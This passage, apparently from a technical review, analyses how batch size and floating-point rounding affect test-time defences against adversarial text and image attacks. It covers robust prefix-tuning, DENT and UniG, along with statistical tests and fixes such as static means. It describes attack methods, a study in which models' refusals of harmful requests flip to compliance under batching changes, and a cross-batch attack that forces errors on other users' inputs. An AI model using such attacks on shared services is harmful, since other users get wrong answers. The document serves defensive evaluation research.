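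For a dependence check, speed matters less than whether the mode covers the whole defence. vLLM and SGLang are built to run a model forwards, but robust prefix-tuning also computes gradients by running backwards through the model. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common attention routine for the backward pass adds numbers in whatever order the cores finish. To make training fully reproducible, the SGLang developers had to replace the attention routine and change several other settings. Running the defence directly in PyTorch gives no general protection either, because PyTorch, according to its documentation, does not guarantee bitwise identical results for calculations that are mathematically the same.

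The rest of the set-up must also stay constant. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics cards can change a model's responses, as batch size can. Batch-invariant kernels do not remove the effect of the number of cards. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* needed additional kernels to get bit-identical results when the number of cards sharing a model changed. The choice of inference engine can matter even more. At a batch size of four, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) measured accuracies between 74.07 and 78.62 percent for the same model on the same mathematics problems in four engines.

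### How often rounding changes a decision

Kadadekar studied whether a model refuses or complies with a harmful request. This two-way decision is closer to text classification than a long answer is. The work combines four studies that each compare a model's responses to the same prompt under different batch conditions. They include ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, so that general instability isn't mistaken for a safety problem.

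In the first study, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters produced 31,410 scored responses, with batch sizes from 1 to 32 in the main comparison. The automatic label changed in 0.51 percent of the safety cases and 0.14 percent of the others. Many of these changes were scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In most of the rest, the model had just worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16 percent, but it depends on one person's judgement.

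The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed in 0.00 to 2.39 percent of cases, depending on the model, and overall they changed about as often as the other labels. How often a model's text changed at all was a good predictor of its fragility, with a correlation of 0.909, but the type of safety training was not. Text changes are much more common than label changes, so an evaluator can find them in a small sample and use them as an early warning.

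The third study varied which other requests were in the batch while keeping its size at eight. It found no overall effect, but it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. Every rate from the first two studies is below that, so the third would have missed an effect of the expected size. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1 percent of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 changes between safe and unsafe responses, 28 were from safe to unsafe, which is a striking imbalance, although the number of cases is small.

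The fourth study gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 cases in which the label had changed before and reran them on one H100 with vLLM. Twenty-two labels changed in the standard mode, but no labels or text changed in the batch-invariant mode. This shows that rounding can account for such label changes, although the result covers only three small models on a single serving stack. The test doesn't measure how common the changes are, because Kadadekar chose the cases for their instability.

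If 0.16 percent of labels change, an evaluator who tests 100 inputs has an 85 percent chance of seeing no change. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,900 inputs, slightly more than the SST-2 test set contains. Scores are also more informative than labels because they can reveal a difference on a single input.

### Separating the defence from rounding

The basic control is to run the undefended model on the same inputs, in the same batches and on the same hardware. Suppose 4 of 1,000 labels change when the undefended model goes from a batch of one to a batch of eight, and 60 change with the defence switched on. Rounding in the model would explain about 4 of the 60, and the evaluator can provisionally attribute the other 56 to the defence. The control should include attacked sentences as well as clean ones, because an attack such as PWWS stops as soon as the label flips.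 This can leave the sentence close to the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change in score can flip it back.

This comparison misses any rounding error that the defence's own optimiser steps amplify. The evaluator can help address this by running every test with the same batch shape, say eight rows of the same padded length. For a defence batch of one, the chosen sentence takes one row and filler text takes the other seven, with the fillers' remainders multiplied by zero so that they don't affect the loss. For a defence batch of eight, all the rows count. The serving batch is eight in both cases, so the model's kernels should add in the same order and any remaining difference should come from the defence. Gond and colleagues found that most kernels treat all the rows of a batch alike, which this method requires, but some routines for combining results from several graphics cards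 do not. Using a single card is therefore safest.

Another test is to repeat the comparison in double precision, which keeps about 16 decimal digits. A difference that comes from rounding should nearly vanish, while one that comes from the loss should stay about the same size. GPT-2-medium's parameters take up about 2.8 gigabytes at this precision.

Batch-invariant execution also removes rounding differences where it covers the whole calculation, but it can't remove a dependence that is part of the defence's mathematics. Xin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if each output is mathematically a function of its own input. Centring breaks this condition. In the two-dimensional example, the remainder of (3, 2) changed sign when its neighbour changed. All the numbers in that example are whole, so nothing is rounded, and batch-invariant kernels would give the same two results.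 A service could therefore turn on the batch-invariant mode, get identical answers every time it ran a fixed batch, and still give a customer a different answer when the other messages changed.

The published figures for robust prefix-tuning don't include such a control, but rounding is unlikely to explain the largest gap. The 13-point gap between full batches and batches of one equals about 240 test sentences. Even the highest rate Kadadekar found would change only about 44 labels in the same test set, and some of those changes would cancel out in the accuracy. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks are different. For attacks where the gap is only a point or two, rounding could account for a noticeable part of it, and an evaluator would need the control to tell.

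## Comparing fixed small batches with adaptive batching

Once an evaluator knows that a defence depends on the batch, the next step is to measure how accuracy changes across the batch sizes a service would use. The evaluator runs the defence several times, changing only the defence batch and keeping the trained model, test texts, number of optimiser steps, step size and hardware the same.

PWWS and TextBugger query the model while they edit a sentence, so running them against the defence at each batch size would produce different texts each time. The evaluator could not then tell a weaker defence from a stronger attack. It is simpler to generate the attacked texts once, against the undefended classifier, and use them throughout, but the result then applies only to transfer attacks.

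A fixed step size can also put some batch sizes at a disadvantage. In robust prefix-tuning, the size of the gradient can depend on the number of inputs, so a step size chosen for full batches may not suit a single sentence. Fixed settings are right for isolating the effect of batch size, but the evaluator can repeat the comparison with a step size tuned for each batch size on development data to see what a service could achieve.

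### Why adaptive batching is a poor reference point

Yang and Liu's main results come from adaptive batching. Their program filled a fixed 12% of the memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, about 2.9 gigabytes, so the number of sentences in a batch depended on their length. If that space held 4,000 tokens, a batch could contain 160 sentences of 25 tokens or 80 of 50. On an 80-gigabyte card, the same setting would allow 9.6 gigabytes and more than three times as many sentences.

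The label "adaptive" therefore covers many different defence batches. Yang and Liu also tested on AG's News, a dataset of news items on four topics. These items are longer than film-review sentences, so fewer fit in a batch. Attacks can also lengthen texts. A universal trigger adds three tokens to every sentence, and GPT-2 often splits each of VIPER's unusual characters into several tokens, so a batch of VIPER texts would hold fewer sentences than a batch of the clean originals. Many programs also sort texts by length to reduce padding. Shorter sentences then end up in larger batches, so the effect of length cannot be separated from that of batch size.

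A series of fixed sizes, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, up to the card's limit, avoids these problems, and another laboratory can reproduce it on different hardware. Evaluators should also state what they did with any sentences left over after the last full batch. Splitting the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 into batches of two or four leaves one over. Unless the program drops it or pads the batch, robust prefix-tuning would process that sentence with the uncentred loss. A single sentence hardly matters, but the remainder could be a noticeable share of a small test set split into large batches.

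### Results on SST-2

Batch size mattered most under the universal trigger. The table gives Yang and Liu's percentages for the classifier with ordinary prefix-tuning, and sentence counts calculated from them.

| Defence batch | Accuracy under the trigger (%) | Sentences right | Change from adaptive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.05 | 92 | −80.67 |
| Adaptive | 85.72 | 1,561 | – |
| Four | 86.66 | 1,578 | +0.94 |
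| Two | 84.73 | 1,543 | −0.99 |
| One | 73.09 | 1,331 | −12.63 |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes when the batch shrinks from two to one, which accounts for 212 of the 230 sentences lost between adaptive batching and batches of one. Batches of four did slightly better than full batches. Going from two to one also changes the loss from centred to uncentred, so the table can't show which change caused the drop.

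A service that handles each message alone would keep about 84 percent of the improvement that the defence brings over the undefended classifier with full batches. Against the four in-sentence attacks, results varied little with batch size. For PWWS, batches of one and adaptive batching differed by 1.10 points.

### How much of the difference could be chance

A different sample of 1,821 sentences would have given slightly different percentages. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracies under two conditions, each measured on its own sample of *n* sentences, the standard error of the difference is

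$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For the trigger, with accuracies of 0.8572 and 0.7309, this gives a standard error of 1.32 points. The gap of 12.63 points is more than nine times as large, so the random choice of sentences can't explain it. The differences between adaptive batching and batches of two or four are both less than one standard error.

For PWWS, where accuracy is near 50 percent, the difference of 1.10 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.66 points. Batch size could still affect PWWS results, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points in one direction to more than 4 in the other, and a loss of 4 points might matter to a service.

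The formula assumes two separate samples, but both conditions used the same test sentences. Some sentences are easy at any batch size and some are hopeless at any batch size, and neither kind is informative about the difference. A paired test looks only at the sentences on which the two conditions disagree. Let *b* be the number that only the first condition gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. If batch size made no difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

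$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance. The PWWS difference amounts to 20 sentences. If the two conditions disagreed on only 30 sentences, split 25 to 5, *z* would be 3.7, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries. If they disagreed on 400, split 210 to 190, *z* would be 1. Both cases produce the same percentages, so a reader needs the individual predictions to tell them apart.

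For the trigger, the totals are enough to show that the difference is statistically significant, even without the individual predictions. The difference *b* − *c* is 230, and *c* can't exceed 260 because full batches gave wrong predictions for 260 sentences. The number of disagreements is therefore between 230 and 750, which puts *z* between 8.4 and 15.2.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, though with corrupted images and no attacks. They gave every method the same sequence of batches and a fresh copy of the model for each of 75 combinations of corruption and severity. TENT, which adjusts a few parameters to make the model's predictions more confident, improved mean accuracy by 13.29 points. EATA, which does this only on images that pass a reliability filter, improved it by 12.25 points. Guha Majumdar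 and Saha decline to rank the two methods because the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

Those intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave far more room for improvement than others, which affects both methods alike. The mean difference between TENT and EATA is 1.04 points and the mean absolute difference is 1.08, so nearly all of the difference favours TENT. A paired test would probably have separated the two methods. Overlapping intervals for two batch sizes are likewise weak evidence that the sizes perform equally.

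In tests on six of the corruptions with batches of 32, 128 and 512, EATA's accuracy rose with each increase in batch size, but TENT's did not rise consistently. An evaluator who tests only one small and one large batch size could miss a peak or a dip between them.

### Errors that batches share

Both calculations treat the sentences as independent. With a shared extra prefix they are not quite independent, because a poorly fitted prefix can spoil several answers at once. If the batches hold *m* sentences each and the correctness of two sentences in a batch has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of about

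$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Even a small correlation matters in a large batch. With *m* = 100 and *ρ* = 0.02, the factor is almost 3, so the standard error for the full-batch condition rises by about 73 percent. The trigger gap would still be about seven standard errors, but a difference of 3 or 4 points could easily go from convincing to doubtful.

Evaluators can deal with this by repeating the whole run several times, shuffling the test set each time so that each sentence has different neighbours. This is especially useful for batches of two, where robust prefix-tuning's centred loss depends only on how the two sentences differ. A pair with the same trigger may get a very different correction from a pair with different triggers. When calculating an interval, the evaluator can resample whole batches rather than single sentences.

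Methods that carry state between batches need repeated runs even at batch size one. On photographs with artificial fog, *The Batch Size Can Be One* reports that recent adaptation methods collapsed in up to two thirds of a hundred runs, so a single run could give a good result or a useless one. The order of inputs also matters. In the same paper, EATA's mean accuracy on corrupted photographs was 38.22 percent when the classes came in random order and 30.78 percent when each class came in one long block. Robust prefix-tuning avoids this source of variation because it starts afresh with every batch.

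### AG's News

Yang and Liu say the gap between batches of one and full batches is smaller on other datasets. On AG's News, it is smaller for the trigger attack but not for every attack. The figures below are again for ordinary prefix-tuning.

| Attack on AG's News | Adaptive (%) | Batches of one (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger | 76.47 | 73.08 | −3.39 |
| PWWS | 53.91 | 46.47 | −7.44 |
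| VIPER | 24.93 | 35.82 | +10.89 |

The trigger gap is about a quarter of its size on SST-2. Against PWWS, which showed no clear difference on SST-2, the defence now scores more than 7 points lower with batches of one than with full batches. Against VIPER, it scores higher with batches of one, and this difference is the largest of the three. The defended classifier does no better against VIPER than random guessing among four topics when batches are full, but does clearly better than guessing with batches of one.

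The standard AG's News test set has 7,600 items. If Yang and Liu used all of them, the changes are about 5 unpaired standard errors for the trigger, 9 for PWWS and 15 for VIPER. With only 1,000 items, the changes for PWWS and VIPER would still exceed three standard errors, but the trigger's would fall below two. So the best-supported differences on this dataset are for PWWS and VIPER, which are in-sentence attacks, although batch size seemed unimportant for such attacks on SST-2.

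Averaging the three attacks would hide these differences, because the mean change is 0.02 points, which would suggest that batch size has no effect. Batches of one would suit a service likely to receive misspelt or disguised text, while full batches would suit a service where synonym swaps are the greater concern. Evaluators should therefore report each attack separately. They should also expect a few false alarms. Testing one clean and five attacked test sets at three batch sizes already makes 18 comparisons with adaptive batching, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about one of these would look significant by chance.

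### Adversarially trained models

Yang and Liu also applied the defence to prefixes they had trained adversarially. Under the trigger, replacing adaptive batching with batches of one lowered accuracy from 91.87 to 87.37 percent on SST-2 and from 87.26 to 87.16 percent on AG's News. The SST-2 drop is 82 sentences, or about 4.5 unpaired standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 230 sentences lost with ordinary training. The AG's News drop is negligible. So adversarial training seems to make the defence less sensitive to batch size under this attack.

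Yang and Liu's SST-2 figures for adversarial training are inconsistent. The paper tests two versions, word-level and sentence-level. In both the main results and the batch-size results, the row without the defence matches the sentence-level version, while the row with the defence mostly matches the word-level version. Subtracting one row from the other to measure the defence's effect would therefore also include the effect of the different training. The defended rows are still useful for comparing batch sizes.

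A matching baseline matters because a test-time defence can add nothing or do harm. Croce and colleagues compared each of the nine image defences they tested with the same model without the defence, and four of the nine weakened a model that was already robust.

### DENT, an image defence tested at many batch sizes

*DENT*, short for defensive entropy minimisation, is the image-classifier defence from *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. It applies the idea behind TENT to adversarial attacks. If the model gives class *c* the probability *p_c*, the entropy of its prediction is

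$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy is high when a model's prediction is uncertain and low when it is confident. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. DENT lowers the entropy to move predictions away from the boundaries between classes. This can fail if the attack has already moved the image well into the wrong class, because lowering the entropy then raises the probability of that class.

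DENT changes the scale and shift that each batch-normalisation layer applies to its output. It can also recompute the layers' means and variances from the test batch and blur the image by an amount it learns during use. The standard version fits one set of scales and shifts to each batch of 128 images, usually in 30 steps, and resets them before the next batch. The dent+ variant fits separate scales and shifts for each image in six steps.

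In the original tests, one adversarially trained model correctly classified 59.5 percent of images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent with DENT and 82.3 percent with dent+. In a later retest, reported in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) found a gain of less than 3 points over adversarial training alone. The original figures are therefore best read as a record of how DENT responds to batch size under one kind of attack.

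*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* covers nine batch sizes from 1 to 256, a much wider range than Yang and Liu tested. It tests each size twice, once with means and variances from training and once with those from the test batch.

| Defence batch | Robust accuracy, training statistics (%) | Robust accuracy, batch statistics (%) | Clean accuracy, batch statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
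| 2 | 69.5 | 35.9 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.8 | 48.3 | 76.3 |
| 16 | 61.9 | 55.3 | 83.4 |
| 128 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 86.1 |
| 256 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 86.5 |

At the usual batch size of 128, the two versions differ by 0.6 points, but at batch size one they differ by almost 65. With batch statistics, the model classifies only 11.1 percent of clean images correctly at batch size one, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With training statistics, clean accuracy stays near 86 percent at every batch size and robust accuracy rises as the batch shrinks, probably because each set of scales and shifts has to suit fewer images. Part of the rise could also come from the attack having more trouble with a defence that adapts closely to each image.

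Dent+ gives each image its own parameters, which might offer the same benefit as small batches, but it also uses a different optimiser, a different step size and an extra loss term. Comparing it with DENT therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separate parameters. The extra term comes from information maximisation, which in its usual form rewards confident predictions for each image and a varied mix of predicted classes across the batch. If these two parts have equal weight, they cancel for a single image, as centring cancels a single activation. The results for dent+ at batches of 128 therefore can't replace a test on one image at a time.

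### Mixed batches and the case for batching in the cloud

A shared correction might fail when only some of the images need it. To test this, *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* put one attacked image into each batch with 15 clean ones. Without DENT, the adversarially trained model had a robust accuracy of 43.8 percent. Ten steps of DENT raised this to 62.4 percent with training statistics and 54.9 percent with batch statistics. The paper's explanation is that clean images already have low entropy, so the one attacked image dominates the update. This is plausible, and such behaviour suits a service in which attacks are rare.

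With training statistics, accuracy on the attacked images fell as their share of the batch grew, from 51.2 percent at a tenth of the batch to 47.6 percent at nine tenths. The scores cover only the attacked images, so they don't measure whether the correction meant for those images lowered accuracy on the clean images in the same batch.

The number of steps affected accuracy more than the mixture did. With a single step, accuracy stayed between 41.4 and 44.7 percent in every mixture, which was no real improvement over the model without DENT. Ten steps improved accuracy but took about 26 times as much computation as the undefended model. Other defences need fewer steps. *TAME* (2026), which adjusts prompts for image-text models during use, gained 15.3 to 25.9 points of average robust accuracy from one step. The results of comparing batch sizes at one step count may therefore not hold at another.

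*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* acknowledges that defending each input separately would be ideal for simplicity and latency. It argues that batches are still practical because cloud services already group requests to use their hardware efficiently, and large systems receive many requests at a time. This argument is reasonable for a busy service, but at 10 requests per second, collecting 128 images would take almost 13 seconds. Using the hardware efficiently also requires a large serving batch but not a large defence batch.

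The argument is also less necessary for an adversarially trained model, where DENT with training statistics did best at batch size one. It matters more for ordinarily trained models. Against a weaker attack, recomputing the statistics from the test batch raised robust accuracy on such a model from 16.8 to 21.2 percent, and a service that handled each image alone would lose that gain.

More recent adaptation methods can perform almost equally well at different batch sizes. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports an accuracy of 43.53 percent with batches of one and 43.59 percent with batches of 64 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. Without adaptation, the model reached 41.83 percent. These images are unusual but not adversarial, so the method's robustness to attack at batch size one would need a separate test.

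## Finding the cause of a gap at batch size one and removing it

Under the universal trigger on SST-2, robust prefix-tuning labels 86.66 percent of sentences correctly with batches of four and 73.09 percent with batches of one. With a batch of one, the program does not subtract the batch mean, because the centred loss is always zero for a single input. It also fits the extra prefix to one sentence instead of four, and a learning rate and number of steps that suit four sentences may not suit one. The right repair depends on which change causes the drop. If the cause is the learning rate or number of steps, it is enough to tune them again on development data, but a missing batch mean needs a substitute.

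### Changing one thing at a time

A grid of tests can separate the effect of centring from the effect of the number of inputs. Each row subtracts a different mean, and each column has a different number of sentences sharing an extra prefix. Yang and Liu ran most of this grid on SST-2. They switched centring off at sizes two and four, and also tried a static mean computed from the correctly classified training examples. The table gives the accuracy under the trigger in percent.

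| Mean subtracted | Batches of one | Batches of two | Batches of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.09 | 78.20 | 80.23 |
| Batch mean | 5.05 (inferred) | 84.73 | 86.66 |
| Static mean | 87.92 | 87.70 | 87.64 |

The 5.05 percent is the undefended classifier's accuracy. Yang and Liu did not run the batch mean at batch size one, but the defence would give the same accuracy there because the extra prefix would stay at zero.

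An evaluator can still test a batch mean with a prefix fitted to one sentence. The program computes the mean of four sentences before the first optimiser step, holds it constant and includes only one of the four in the loss, so the other three affect only the mean. The evaluator then compares this with ordinary batches of four that use the same constant mean. The two setups differ only in how many sentences share the prefix.

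The grid does not include the optimiser's settings. Yang and Liu used Adam and tuned its initial learning rate and number of steps on development data, but they do not list the values chosen for each batch size, so part of the gap could come from settings that favour larger batches. To check this, an evaluator can attack the 872 development sentences in every cell of the grid, using perhaps four learning rates with 5 and 10 steps, and then run the best of the eight combinations once on the test set. It also helps to record the loss before and after the steps. If the loss hardly falls, the settings are probably wrong, but if it falls a long way and the sentence still gets the wrong label, the optimiser has worked and the objective is at fault.

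### Why the gap does not split into two parts

Switching centring off at a batch size of four lowers accuracy by 6.43 points. Shrinking the batch from four to one, still without centring, lowers it by another 7.14 points. When the changes are made in this order, centring seems to account for slightly less than half of the full 13.57-point gap and batch size for the rest.

This split assumes that going from four inputs to one costs 7.14 points whichever mean the program subtracts. The results with a static mean contradict that. Batches of four reach 87.64 percent, so batches of one should reach about 80.5 percent, but they reach 87.92. Working in the other direction, adding 7.14 points to 87.92 would put batches of four at about 95 percent, which is higher than the defended classifier's accuracy on clean sentences. The difference between the two effects of batch size is

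$$(80.23-73.09)-(87.64-87.92)=7.42\ \text{points}$$

The unpaired standard error of this figure is about 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The already high accuracy with a static mean doesn't fully explain it either, because the difference also appears in the odds of a correct answer. Going from one input to four raises the odds by half without centring, from 2.7 to 4.1, but lowers them slightly with a static mean, from 7.3 to 7.1.

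Batch size therefore matters when the program subtracts nothing but has little effect once it subtracts a static mean. As a result, the gain from the static mean depends on batch size. It is 14.83 points at size one, 9.50 at size two and 7.41 at size four.

Yang and Liu suggest that optimising over a small batch may work better than optimising over one input at a time, but that alone would not explain why larger batches don't help with a static mean. Sharing a prefix may also limit the harm from the uncentred loss, whose target surface is misplaced, because a prefix shared by four sentences can't follow that target as closely as a prefix fitted to one. With a static mean the target is in the right place, so there is less harm to limit. An evaluator could test this by adding optimiser steps at batch size one. If the explanation is right, accuracy without a mean should start to fall as the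 steps increase, and accuracy with a static mean should hold up better.

The static mean may also have an advantage over the batch mean under this attack because, unlike the batch mean, it does not cancel a displacement that sentences with the same trigger share. The evidence for this is weak. The static mean is ahead by 2.97 points at batch size two, about 2.6 standard errors, but by less than one standard error at batch size four.

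### What the static mean costs

The static mean adds one vector of 1,024 numbers for each of three layers, about 12 kilobytes, to the 12 megabytes of projection matrices that the defence already stores. Its main drawback is lower accuracy against other attacks. The table compares batches of one with and without the static mean on SST-2, using Yang and Liu's percentages and sentence counts calculated from them.

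| Attack | No mean (%) | Static mean (%) | Change in sentences right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.64 | 92.53 | −2 |
| PWWS | 51.46 | 49.48 | −36 |
| VIPER | 43.99 | 40.25 | −68 |
| SCPN | 58.32 | 58.43 | +2 |
| TextBugger | 46.73 | 48.98 | +41 |
| Universal trigger | 73.09 | 87.92 | +270 |

The changes for PWWS and TextBugger are each less than 1.5 unpaired standard errors. The 3.74-point loss under VIPER is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be borderline on its own. But the static mean also did worse than both alternatives under VIPER at batch sizes two and four, by 1.32 to 5.16 points. These comparisons make a real loss more likely, although they are not independent evidence because they reuse the same sentences.

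Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on which attacks the service faces. If triggers and VIPER texts were equally common, the service would gain about four times as much as it lost. An attacker who can choose freely would pick VIPER, the most damaging of the five attacks both before and after the repair. Against VIPER, the static mean lowers accuracy from 43.99 to 40.25 percent.

Yang and Liu tested the static mean only with ordinary prefix-tuning on SST-2, citing lack of time, and results may differ in other cases. On AG's News, batches of one already beat full batches under VIPER without any mean, and a static mean might reduce that advantage. The trigger gap is also smaller on AG's News and with adversarially trained prefixes, so there is less to gain from closing it.

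### Mixing stored and current statistics

A static mean describes the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews and put to work on customer messages may produce activations around a different mean, and the defence would then pull correct activations towards the wrong place. One response is to blend the stored mean with a mean from current inputs. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, did this for the batch-normalisation layers of image classifiers:

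$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

*μₛ* is the stored mean from training, *μₜ* is the mean of the *n* current inputs, and *N* weights *μₛ* as if it came from *N* extra inputs. They use the same weights for the variance. When *N* = 0, only the current inputs count, and as *N* grows, the result approaches *μₛ*. For fewer than 32 current inputs, they recommend an *N* between 8 and 128.

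For a defence that has one activation *h* per request, the current mean of a single request is *h* itself, so

$$h-\bar\mu=h-\frac{N\mu_s+h}{N+1}=\frac{N}{N+1}\,(h-\mu_s)$$

For the request (3, 2) in the two-dimensional example, with a static mean of (2, 1) and *N* = 16, the second coordinate of the mixed mean is 18/17, or about 1.06, and the remainder is 0.94 instead of 1. The loss is 16/17 of the static-mean loss for every possible extra prefix, so the same prefix minimises both, and Adam largely cancels the constant factor. For a single request, mixing is therefore effectively the same as using a static mean, and it does not adapt to current traffic. If the program computes the mixed mean once and holds it constant, the result is slightly worse, because the target moves 1/17 of the way towards the request's original activation, which is the wrong direction if the request is an attack.

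Adapting to a single image reduced error in Schneider and colleagues' tests. A batch-normalisation layer also averages over positions within an image, so one image supplies many values. They measured error on corrupted photographs on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. A standard classifier scored 76.7 without adaptation. Adapting to one image with *N* = 16 lowered this to 71.4, and adapting to large batches lowered it to 62.2. Without the stored statistics, the classifier needed about eight images to match its unadapted score. The corruptions were not designed to cause errors, so these figures are not evidence of robustness to attack.

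When the defence batch contains several requests, mixing reduces their influence on one another. Each request has a weight of 1/(*N* + *n*) in the mean, which is 5 percent for four requests and *N* = 16, compared with 25 percent in an ordinary batch mean. Wu, Jia and colleagues propose stored statistics as a protection against this influence. In their tests on corrupted photographs, an attacker who controlled 5 percent of a batch could force chosen errors on other people's images with a success rate above 92 percent.

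*MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. If five requests have values of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the mean and the median are both 2. If an attacker changes the 3 to 53, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 2. The median protects well against a few extreme inputs, but it still depends on the batch, so other requests can move it. It also doesn't solve the problem at batch size one, where the median equals the input and the centred loss is again zero.

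### Adding stored examples to the batch

Instead of a stored mean, a service can keep a few training examples and process them with each request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks*, use this solution for an image defence called UniG. It is meant for attackers who send many slightly different versions of an image and watch how the output probabilities change. Just before the classifier's last layer, UniG multiplies the features by factors close to 1. It fits these factors so that different images in the batch have similar gradients, and the attacker then learns only a weak, general direction in which to change the image. The loss is

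$$\sum_{i=1}^{b-1}\left(\hat g_i-\hat g_{i+1}\right)^2$$

where *b* is the number of images and *ĝᵢ* is the gradient for image *i*. With one image the sum has no terms, so UniG has nothing to optimise, much as centring leaves robust prefix-tuning with a constant loss. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore join the single test image with ten training images.

They tested this on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with an attack called Square, limited to 100 queries per image.

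| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.26 | 38.79 |
| UniG, batches of 256 | 94.26 | 81.90 |
| UniG, one image and ten from training | 94.26 | 72.24 |
| Random noise | 91.14 | 65.04 |
| DENT, one image | 83.22 | 5.32 |

With the ten stored images, UniG keeps about 78 percent of the improvement it brings with full batches, and clean accuracy does not change. DENT, without such a repair, does much worse at size one than no defence at all. But 100 queries is a mild attack. With 2,500 queries, accuracy falls to 0.46 percent for the undefended classifier and to 77.80 percent for UniG with full batches. Wu, Chen and colleagues give no single-image result for this stronger attack.

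The same idea would work mathematically in robust prefix-tuning. If a service put ten stored sentences beside each request and subtracted the mean of all eleven, the request's remainder would be 10/11 of what it would be if the service subtracted the mean of the ten stored sentences alone. This is the mixed mean with *N* = 10, except that the stored mean comes from only ten sentences, so it would be much less precise than a static mean from SST-2's 6,920 training sentences. The stored sentences would, however, add their own remainders to the loss, which would discourage a prefix that disturbs ordinary text. This might reduce harm to clean messages, but each optimiser step would have to process eleven sentences instead of one.

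### Making several views of one input

A defence can also fill a batch with altered copies, or views, of the one input it has to classify. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short captions such as "a photo of a cat". The next two defences adjust a few trainable vectors that CLIP processes along with its normal input.

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes 63 views of an image by random cropping and flipping, adds the original, and keeps the 10% of views with the most confident predictions. One optimiser step then makes the averaged prediction more confident and moves the mean and variance of the views' activations closer to stored values from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On eleven datasets, with one version of CLIP, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack by 36.6 points compared with the same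 model using vectors fixed after adversarial training. The adjustment took 0.095 to 0.166 seconds per image.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, argue that making the averaged prediction more confident can backfire under attack. Write *H* for entropy and *p̄* for the average of the predictions *p_b* over *B* views. Then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}H(p_b)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)$$

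KL measures how far each view's prediction is from the average. If the attacked original gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and a cropped view gives it 0.2, the average is about 0.6, and reducing the KL term pulls the cropped view towards the wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues drop that term and make each view's own prediction more confident. They then take a weighted vote that favours views whose features resemble those of other views. An attacked original's features usually differ from the rest, so it gets a weight close to zero.

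Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from averaging the views' predictions, not from the optimisation. Across eight datasets, mean robust accuracy was 2.4 percent for the undefended model, 41.3 percent with averaging alone, and 45.8 percent with the full method. Clean accuracy was 53.2, 50.6 and 53.7 percent, respectively. Fewer views are often enough. On UCF101, a set of images of human actions, cutting the number of views from 64 to 16 reduced robust accuracy from 41.0 to 40.0 percent and the time per image from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds.

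These results are for transfer attacks. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses the same procedure for R-TPT and two other defences. An attacker who expects random crops could look for changes that survive them.

Making views of a sentence is harder than cropping a photograph, because small edits can reverse its meaning. Suppose a program deletes each word with a probability of 30 percent. If each token of a three-token trigger were a separate word, the program would remove at least one of them in about 66 percent of the views, which might be enough to break the trigger. But it would also delete the "not" from "not good" in 30 percent of the views. Replacing words with synonyms is less drastic, although PWWS itself uses synonyms to cause errors.

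Robust prefix-tuning would also need a static mean to work well with views, because centring on the mean of the views could hide a trigger that survived in all of them.

### Giving each request its own parameters

*SLOT* (2025) describes a method that fits a small vector for each prompt in a batch, so that the language model better predicts the words of that prompt. The method then adds the vector to the model's final hidden features while the model writes its answer. It is meant to improve answers and is not a defence, but it is an example of a language model adapting to each prompt within a shared serving batch.

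In robust prefix-tuning, engineers could give each request its own extra prefix and norm, and use a static mean. Each answer would then be the same as in a batch of one, apart from rounding. Memory would not be an obstacle, since a full prefix takes up 1.9 megabytes and 32 of them would need about 61 megabytes. With a static mean, batches of one do as well as larger ones, so sharing a prefix brings no measured gain in accuracy to justify making each answer depend on the other requests in the batch.

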